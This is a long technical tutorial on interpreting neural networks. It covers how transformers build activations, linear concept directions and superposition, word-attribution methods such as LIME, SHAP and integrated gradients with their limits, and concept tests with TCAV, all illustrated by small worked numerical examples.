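# Interpreting Neural Networks with Concept-Based Explanations and Sparse Autoencoders

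## What a network's internal representations are and what it means to explain them

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network computes in terms of properties a person can name, such as "expresses joy", "is a proper noun" or "contains wheels". A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the intermediate results are lists of unlabeled numbers. Concept-based methods name patterns in those lists and estimate how much each pattern contributes to the output. Many of these methods began with image classifiers. The most used tool for language models is now the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits the first one's internal numbers into a large set of candidate concepts. People usually want these explanations to debug a network, look for bias or check safety.

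### From a sentence to a score

Given the unfinished sentence "We are thrilled to", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a large table of learned numbers. This gives one list of numbers per token, all of the same length. Apart from any information about position, the list for "thrilled" is the same in every sentence at this stage.

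The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix in information from their lists. This is how the list for "to" comes to include information about "thrilled". The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (one common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers just after the non-linear function are neurons in the strict sense used in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

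Neither block overwrites the token's list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation, and every method described below starts from activations. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. But a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the outputs of 100 times as many neurons share those entries.

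After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by the unembedding matrix, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. After "We are thrilled to", one would expect "announce" to get a high logit and "banana" a low one. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Since the activation is itself the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components, each logit can be split into a contribution from each of these. Ferrando and colleagues write this out in full, leaving aside the normalisation steps.

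Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this technique, called the logit lens, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Researchers have used the logit lens and a refined version of it to recover facts that a model was explicitly told not to reveal, which is fairly direct evidence that activations contain information that doesn't appear in the output.

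A classifier differs from a language model mainly at the end, where its last matrix has one column per class. An emotion classifier built on BERT, an older transformer whose attention runs in both directions, might have six columns, for sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. Such a classifier usually computes its scores from the activation of a special marker at the start of the text.

### Concepts as directions

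An activation with d entries is a point in a space of d dimensions. The working assumption behind most concept methods is that a nameable property corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the distance of the point along the direction measures how strongly the property is present. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". In symbols, with d₁, d₂ and so on for the directions and a₁, a₂ and so on for the strengths:

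activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Only this last step is linear. The network may need many layers of non-linear computation to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic, but the claim is about how it stores the answer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect linear storage. Each block begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron needs only one step to pick up a property stored along a direction, while a property stored along a curved surface would take several layers to extract.

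The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that many assume the hypothesis is true. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, reportedly got 75% of word analogies right on early tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier could tell from the activations whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", which showed that the activations already held the information in linear form.

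There are also plain counterexamples to the claim that networks encode every property as a direction. Some language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, and a recurrent network (an older design that processes text step by step) stored token positions in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that transformers almost certainly don't encode everything as clean directions, but that for some properties a direction is a good approximation over a useful range. This seems about right. Lee and colleagues add that the weaker claim, that some properties are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any property that doesn't fit can be counted as an exception. They recommend stating the model, layer, property and data each time. Someone judging an explanation can ask for the same four details,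 because a claim like "the model has a direction for honesty" can't be checked without them.

### Why single neurons look muddled

The most convenient directions would be individual neurons, which are more likely to represent something meaningful than individual entries of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix connected to it to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so there is no reason for the 300th entry to represent anything in particular. In a feed-forward block, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so an arbitrary rotation would generally change the outputs. This gives some reason to expect training to align properties with individual neurons.

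Some neurons respond mainly to one concept. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves and to little else. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic. A high value on one of them doesn't show which of its triggers was in the input.

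One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which earlier work had suggested and Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. According to this hypothesis, networks store more properties than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap, the presence of one property slightly changes the readings for others. The benefit of storing more properties may outweigh this interference if most properties are absent from most inputs.

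Their demonstration used tiny networks trained to compress five made-up properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

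In the pentagon arrangement, five directions of length 1, labelled A to E in order, are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The reading for each property is the activation's component along that property's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only A above zero. If A and C are both present, the method fails, because their sum points along B. The reading is then 0.62 for B, which is absent, and 0.19 each for A and C. If the properties are independent and each is absent 90% of the time, a given pair occurs together in about 1% of inputs, so this failure adds little to the average error.

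This shows that superposition can happen, but not whether it accounts for the polysemantic neurons in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. Three later findings complicate the question.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first input, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss (the error measure that training minimises) of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for the first two inputs, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, though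 nothing is in superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a still simpler way this can happen. The directions that represent properties can be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons. With two neurons and two such properties at 45 degrees to them, both neurons respond to both properties.

Overlap can also be useful, although the 2022 account treats interference mostly as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words occurred in passages of real text. The networks learned overlapping directions for words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. Related words formed clusters and the months formed a circle, much as in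 full-sized language models. The effect was strongest when the network had little capacity or when training penalised large weights.

Neurons may be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

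Superposition remains a reasonable working hypothesis, and it influences the design of interpretability tools. If a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, its neurons cannot be matched one-to-one with concepts, and researchers have to search for a larger set of directions.

### Which words mattered, and what the network made of them

Someone who asks why a network gave a certain output may want to know which parts of the input contributed to it. Input attribution gives each word, token or pixel a score for its contribution. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library of the same name, applies one such method to a BERT emotion classifier with the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" The classifier predicts joy, and the method attributes most of that prediction to "thrilled".

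That locates the evidence but doesn't show what the network represented when it processed the word. The activation might encode happiness, intensity of any kind, or the tone of a press release, and each would lead to different mistakes on other sentences. If it encodes intensity, for example, the network might treat a furious complaint the same way. To find out which concepts the network represented, we have to examine its activations, because scores on words can't identify them.

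A network can represent information without using it, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two. For example, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) might recover a sentence's tense from an emotion classifier with high accuracy even though tense has no effect on the score for joy. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes as expected. Poché and colleagues set a demanding standard that covers both representation and use, under which a person can simulate the model if they can predict the concepts from the input and the output from the concepts.

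### Kinds of concept method

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes the field by splitting a network in two at some layer. The first part turns an input into an activation, and the second turns the activation into an output. A concept is a function that gives every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Methods differ in when they introduce concepts and where those concepts come from.

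Post-hoc methods look for concepts in the activations of a trained network without changing it. Concept bottleneck models instead build the concepts in from the start. The first part of the model outputs one number per named concept, and the second part makes its prediction from those numbers alone. This guarantee is weaker in variants that pass a whole vector for each concept because, as Kůr and colleagues note, the vector can carry predictive information beyond the concept's presence.

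In supervised methods, a person specifies the concepts beforehand, usually with labelled examples. Unsupervised methods find patterns first, and a person names them afterwards.

| | Named in advance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Found after training | TCAV: learns a direction from labelled examples and tests whether a class score is sensitive to it | ICE: factorises an image classifier's activations into recurring parts; sparse autoencoders |
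| Built in | Concept bottleneck models | ProtoPNet: compares parts of an image with prototypes learned without concept labels |

The choice depends largely on the model and data available. A bottleneck requires control over training and, in its supervised form, concept labels for the training data. For a language model that someone else trained, only the methods in the top row are possible. Within that row, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) distinguishes supervised methods, which check whether a network encodes a given concept, from unsupervised ones, which try to find out what it has learned. Supervised methods miss any concept that nobody thought to test for. Unsupervised methods can find unexpected concepts, but a person then has to name them, and the name may be wrong.

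Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as which concepts were active in a sentence and which ones moved the score. A global explanation covers a class or the whole model, such as which concepts generally push towards "joy". *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists every input attribution method in its table of methods for language models as local. This makes sense because scores on the words of one sentence do not transfer to a sentence with other words. Concept methods can work at either scale because a concept can recur across thousands of sentences. Poché and colleagues note that the local analysis often builds on the global one.

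### A classifier with two numbers

A cut-down emotion classifier keeps the arithmetic manageable. Suppose that the activation just before the last layer has two entries, where the standard small BERT has 768. For the sentence "We are thrilled to announce the results", the first part of the network produces the activation h = (2.2, 1.6). The second part computes the logit for "joy" as twice the first number minus the second:

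2 × 2.2 − 1.6 = 2.8

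## Starting with input attribution, and when it is not enough

Input attribution can show which of the sentence's seven words raised the joy score of 2.8, without concept labels or extra training. According to Poché and colleagues, it usually requires 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. Finding concepts takes minutes in a small experiment and can take hours with a large sparse autoencoder. So it makes sense to try attribution first and look for concepts only if attribution doesn't answer the question.

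All the methods below compare the model's output on the real input with its output when some or all of that input is missing. A network has no built-in way to represent a missing word, so the user has to choose a stand-in, called the baseline.

### Four ways to score a word

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change. With f for the model's score and x for the input,

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

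If removing "thrilled" lowered the joy logit from 2.8 to 0.8, that word would score 2.0. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same operation to words, phrases, single entries of word embeddings and hidden units. It also looks for cases where removal improves the prediction, which suggests that the model was relying on something it should have ignored.

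The user can test a word's importance by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or setting its embedding to zero, and these methods may give different results. The output may also change more because the damaged text is unusual than because the word is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a removal test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs damaged in the same way. A mask token is a fair replacement in BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but not in a model trained only to continue ordinary text.

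LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes random sets of words, runs the model on each damaged text and fits a linear model to the results. It chooses the numbers φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M)]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the text and 0 if it isn't, and φᵢ is that word's score. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the damaged text and the original grows. A cap on the number of words with non-zero scores keeps the explanation short. The user has to choose what replaces a missing word and set σ, which controls how much the heavily damaged texts count.

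Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start with an empty text, add the words in some order, and note how much the score changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't contain i, and M is the total number of words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that these are the only additive scores that account for the whole output, give nothing to absent inputs, and never fall for an input when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

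SHAP defines f(S), the value of a subset S of the inputs, as the model's average output given those inputs. Implementations often treat the inputs as independent and fill in the missing ones with values from other examples, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data. A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them and fits LIME's regression with weights derived from the Shapley formula. LIME's original weights are rules of thumb, and its scores need not add up to the model's output. Palikhe and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to choose SHAP's baseline for language models.

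Integrated gradients uses derivatives. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and it misses any effect that has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

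score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. For text, the inputs are the entries of each word's embedding, and a word's score is the sum of its entries' scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they admit that this baseline is not a valid text. They found that 20 to 300 steps along the line were usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

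### Two correct answers for "not good"

Suppose that a model computes sentiment as good × (1 − 2 × not), where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Four runs describe the whole model:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | 1 |
| not | 0 |
| not good | −1 |

Occlusion removes one word at a time from "not good" and subtracts the resulting score from the original score of −1. Without "good" the score is 0, so "good" gets −1 − 0 = −1. Without "not" the score is 1, so "not" gets −1 − 1 = −2.

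Integrated gradients starts from the empty text and gradually adds both words at the same rate. At a fraction α of the way, the derivative with respect to "good" is 1 − 2α, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The derivative with respect to "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The scores are therefore 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", and they add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the empty text.

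Shapley values agree with integrated gradients here, because "good" adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes after "not". The two methods don't always agree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. LIME's scores for "not good" depend on how it weights the four texts (the empty text, "not", "good" and "not good"). With equal weights, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1. As the weight on the empty text shrinks towards zero, the scores approach −1 for "good" and −2 for "not".

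Both answers are correct under each method's definition. Occlusion measures how the model's output changes when one word is removed from the text. Integrated gradients takes the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for a blank baseline, and divides it among the words. If the baseline were the text "good" instead, integrated gradients would give "not" −2 and "good" 0.

The model lets "not" reverse the effect of "good", which a single number per word can't show. Deleting "good" moves the score from −1 to 0, so a user who sees 0 for the word could wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. A score of −1 could make "good" look like a negative word to the model, although it scores 1 on its own. The occlusion scores also add up to −3 for a text that scores −1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs.

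### The impossibility theorem

The misleading 0 is an example of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the (average) output at the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. The models must also come from a class, such as ordinary ReLU networks, that can combine any local behaviour the user might ask about with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the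 user is asking about. The inputs must be continuous, so the theorem as stated covers embedding entries but not variables that only record whether a word is present.

We can see why the result holds from a model with one input, where completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). Two models can both output 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, even though the first rises in a straight line and the second climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.75 before falling to 1. Both get a score of 1, but a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The full proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

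Suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the attribution scores alone, whether a model is rising or falling near x. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of correctly classifying a falling model, taken over all falling models in the class, and its specificity is the equivalent for rising models. Random guessing, such as a coin flip that ignores the scores, has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule based on the scores can get a higher total.

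Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether to raise or lower an input, such as a credit score, to get a better result. In spurious-input detection, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to something like a watermark on an X-ray. A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether trained networks have this problem in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

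Their remedy is to define the task and query the model directly. For example, one can test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1% by trying many such changes. About 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so this won't work for a whole image. For "not good" it takes four runs, and the table above is a better explanation than any of the scores. Users who want to know what happens when an input changes, and who can change it themselves, have little reason to infer the answer from an attribution.

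A second difficulty is that when inputs are correlated, equally good models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no single ranking of all the inputs can then be faithful to every model. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.52) between attributions for models that differed only in their random seeds. An attribution for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both are equally accurate.

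### Maps that survive random weights

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods meet this requirement on image classifiers, where the attribution scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the networks on shuffled labels.

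Maps from plain gradients changed substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, barely changed even when no trained weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

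Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed sanity checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the usual test images contain one centred object, which a saliency map may highlight even when the network is random. They made images that paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the labelled object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network.

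Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the test gives noisy maps better scores, since two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues judged methods by blurring parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output, guided backpropagation beat both plain and integrated gradients.

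Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text. They also found that when a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input's pattern appears in the attributions whatever the weights are.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems a little strong for any single test, because Yona and Greenfeld found that the choice of images can cause a failure. The check is still easy to run on one's own model, preferably with signed scores, and a map that doesn't change needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

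### When every token is a prediction

A language model that writes a 50-token answer makes 50 predictions, and each needs its own attribution. The usual approach is to generate the answer once and hold it fixed. For each output token, the software computes the token's log-probability given the prompt and the earlier output tokens, and measures how it depends on each of those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this by feeding the original tokens back in, so that the model can't generate a different answer. The result is a table with a row for each output token and a column for each token before it. In an example from Poché and colleagues, the token with the most influence on "models" is "language", which comes immediately before it in the output and isn't in the prompt.

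In a long answer, this can hide where the information came from. If the model uses an intermediate result it has generated, the final token may depend mainly on that result and only indirectly on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the rows into a graph to trace credit back through the generated reasoning. In sentence-deletion tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, the graph beat single rows in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11% across the experiments.

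Users of closed models may not have access to probabilities, but they can still sample answers. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) removes pieces of the prompt, collects ten answers for each version, and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". It then applies Kernel SHAP to the proportions to score each piece. The scores depend on how the prompt is divided. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini correctly declined to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to someone who won't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones, but only smaller pieces showed that the answer depended on tartare being the "signature and only dish". Using the smaller pieces raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96.

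Removal is less reliable with large models, which may have memorized the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that, in tests on biographies, models can still produce plausible text from memory after the source sentences are removed. A low score may therefore mean that the model could produce the same answer another way. Comparisons between methods can also mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better just because its test inputs keep more of the text.

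When the weights are available, layer-wise relevance propagation is faster than occlusion, because one backward pass scores every token, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how the method redistributes the logit backwards through the network, with rules for each type of layer that keep the total constant. Attention makes this harder because it multiplies computed quantities together and passes some of them through a softmax. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, adds rules for these steps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the difference between two tokens' logits to study why models fail on realistic benchmarks. AttnLRP doesn't strictly preserve the total, but the paper uses it because its scores are more faithful than those from the alternatives.

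*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttnLRP's rules for products can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. To see how this can happen in the "not good" model, suppose a rule splits the relevance of any product equally between its two factors. If the model is written as good × (1 − 2 × not), the whole score of −1 is one product, so "good" gets −0.5. If it is written as good − 2 × (good × not), "good" gets 1 from the first term and −1 from its half of the second, for a total of 0. The paper also reports that sending no relevance back through the softmax brought the scores closer to those from removing tokens one at a time, especially in the middle and later layers. The rules for transformers are still unsettled, so removing a few of the highest-scoring tokens is a useful check.

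### What a score per word can express

Attribution is most useful when the model depends on part of the input that shouldn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Those words are enough to reveal the problem, so no concept method is needed. Attribution is also useful for checking which passage of a document an answer depended on.

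Attribution scores describe the model, not the subject it was trained on. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and relevance propagation among the methods that give weight to inputs like the second sensor, even though its readings have no statistical association with the signal. A doctor who read such a score as evidence about a disease would be misled, even if the score described the model accurately.

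As the "thrilled" example showed, attribution also can't identify which property of a highlighted word or region mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of image patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole photograph. *Signal or noise?* notes that when a T-wave is highlighted in an electrocardiogram, the relevant property could be its height, its shape or the length of the interval it ends. For "thrilled", the user could swap in "furious" and see whether the joy score stays high, but the two words, like almost any pair, differ in more than intensity. A more direct way to test a specific guess, such as intensity, is to collect examples that have the property and look for it in the activations.

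## Testing for a concept you can already name

Suppose we suspect that the joy classifier responds to intense writing of any kind. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test this, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV represents intensity as a direction in the network's activations and measures how the joy score changes along that direction. The user needs a trained network, some intense sentences and some that aren't intense. The sentences don't have to come from the training data.

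### From examples to a score

The user runs both sets through the network, records their activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier (a linear probe) to tell the two groups apart. The probe learns weights w and an offset b, and predicts that the concept is present wherever w · h + b is positive. The boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface, and the vector w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept examples. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.

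The next step is to see what happens to a class score when an activation moves slightly along v. With g for the part of the network that turns the activation h into the logit for a class, the directional derivative for input x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

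Suppose that in the two-number classifier, intense sentences have an average activation of (2.0, 1.5) and random sentences an average of (1.0, 0.5). The simplest linear classifier uses the difference between these averages as its direction, which is (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The joy logit is twice the first number minus the second, so its gradient is (2, −1). This gives S = 2 × 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.71, which is positive, so moving the activation towards intensity raises the joy logit.

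The last step of this classifier is linear, so the derivative is 0.71 for every sentence. The TCAV score is therefore 1, and no direction could score between 0 and 1. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports the same effect in the last layers of two image classifiers, where each run scored exactly 0 or 1. Because the derivative there has the same sign for every input, a score of 1 is not independent evidence from hundreds of inputs.

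### Seven positive derivatives out of ten

At an earlier layer, the derivative can differ between inputs. Suppose that ten joyful sentences give these values:

0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, −0.9, −1.2, −0.8

Seven of the ten derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.7. This seems to show that intensity usually supports joy, even though the average derivative is −0.275, because the seven positive values are close to zero and the three negative ones are large. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on signs and that a different measure could include size. A derivative of zero counts as "not positive", so a concept with no effect scores 0, the same as one that always lowers the class score.

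In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the version they recommend for estimating probabilities, each input contributes Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is how much S would typically vary if the user retrained the CAV on new examples. Under their assumptions, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If τ is 0.1 for all ten sentences, the seven small positive values contribute between 0.54 and 0.66 each, the three large negative ones contribute almost nothing, and the score falls from 0.7 to 0.41.

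This summarizes the signs better, but it still doesn't measure size, because −0.9 and −9 both count as roughly zero. Reporting the average derivative and its spread alongside the score takes no extra work.

### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each with a new batch of random counterexamples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and correct for multiple comparisons. Later work often compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two random sets, which shows how far a meaningless direction's score can be from 0.5. The melanoma audit used 20 runs for each concept and 20 for the random comparison.

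The test is easy to pass. With 500 runs, an average of 0.52 can be statistically significant. If only the counterexamples change between runs, the test also can't detect a badly chosen concept set, because every run repeats the same mistake. The melanoma audit drew new concept examples for each run as well, which is safer.

Some evidence for TCAV's accuracy comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known. Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. The networks relied on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers the balance depended on how often the captions had been correct. TCAV scores closely followed both patterns, whereas people shown saliency maps identified the more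 important source only 52% of the time.

### Choosing examples, a classifier and a layer

Kim and colleagues used only thirty pictures per concept to find that "arms" mattered more than other concepts to a network's "dumbbell" class. Random counterexamples are usually easy to collect, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, including a BERT sentiment classifier and the 1.7-billion-parameter language model SmolLM2.

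But in most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score did not fall. If the true derivative for an input is zero, the estimate lands randomly just above or below zero, and reducing the error doesn't stop the sign from flipping. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several moderately sized sets and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all of them and using graded votes. Under their model, this can match the average from the split method with about a third less variance. Both approaches make the score more stable, but a near-zero derivative still isn't evidence of an effect.

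People also have to be able to label the examples consistently, because a CAV has no clear meaning if two people can't agree on which examples show the concept. In *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026) used GPT-5 to label moments in lecture videos for TCAV, but first had two people label a sample. Agreement was almost perfect for 10 of the 15 concepts. It was much lower for three others, including whether the speaker was hinting that something was important.

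Counterexamples define the direction as much as the concept examples do. In the two-number classifier, suppose the user replaces the random sentences with calm, cheerful ones whose average activation is (1.6, 0.5). The difference from the intense sentences is now (0.4, 1.0), the derivative is −0.19, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. The direction now partly represents "less cheerful". Kim and colleagues use this dependence deliberately in relative CAVs, such as one for stripes trained against dots and mesh instead of random pictures.

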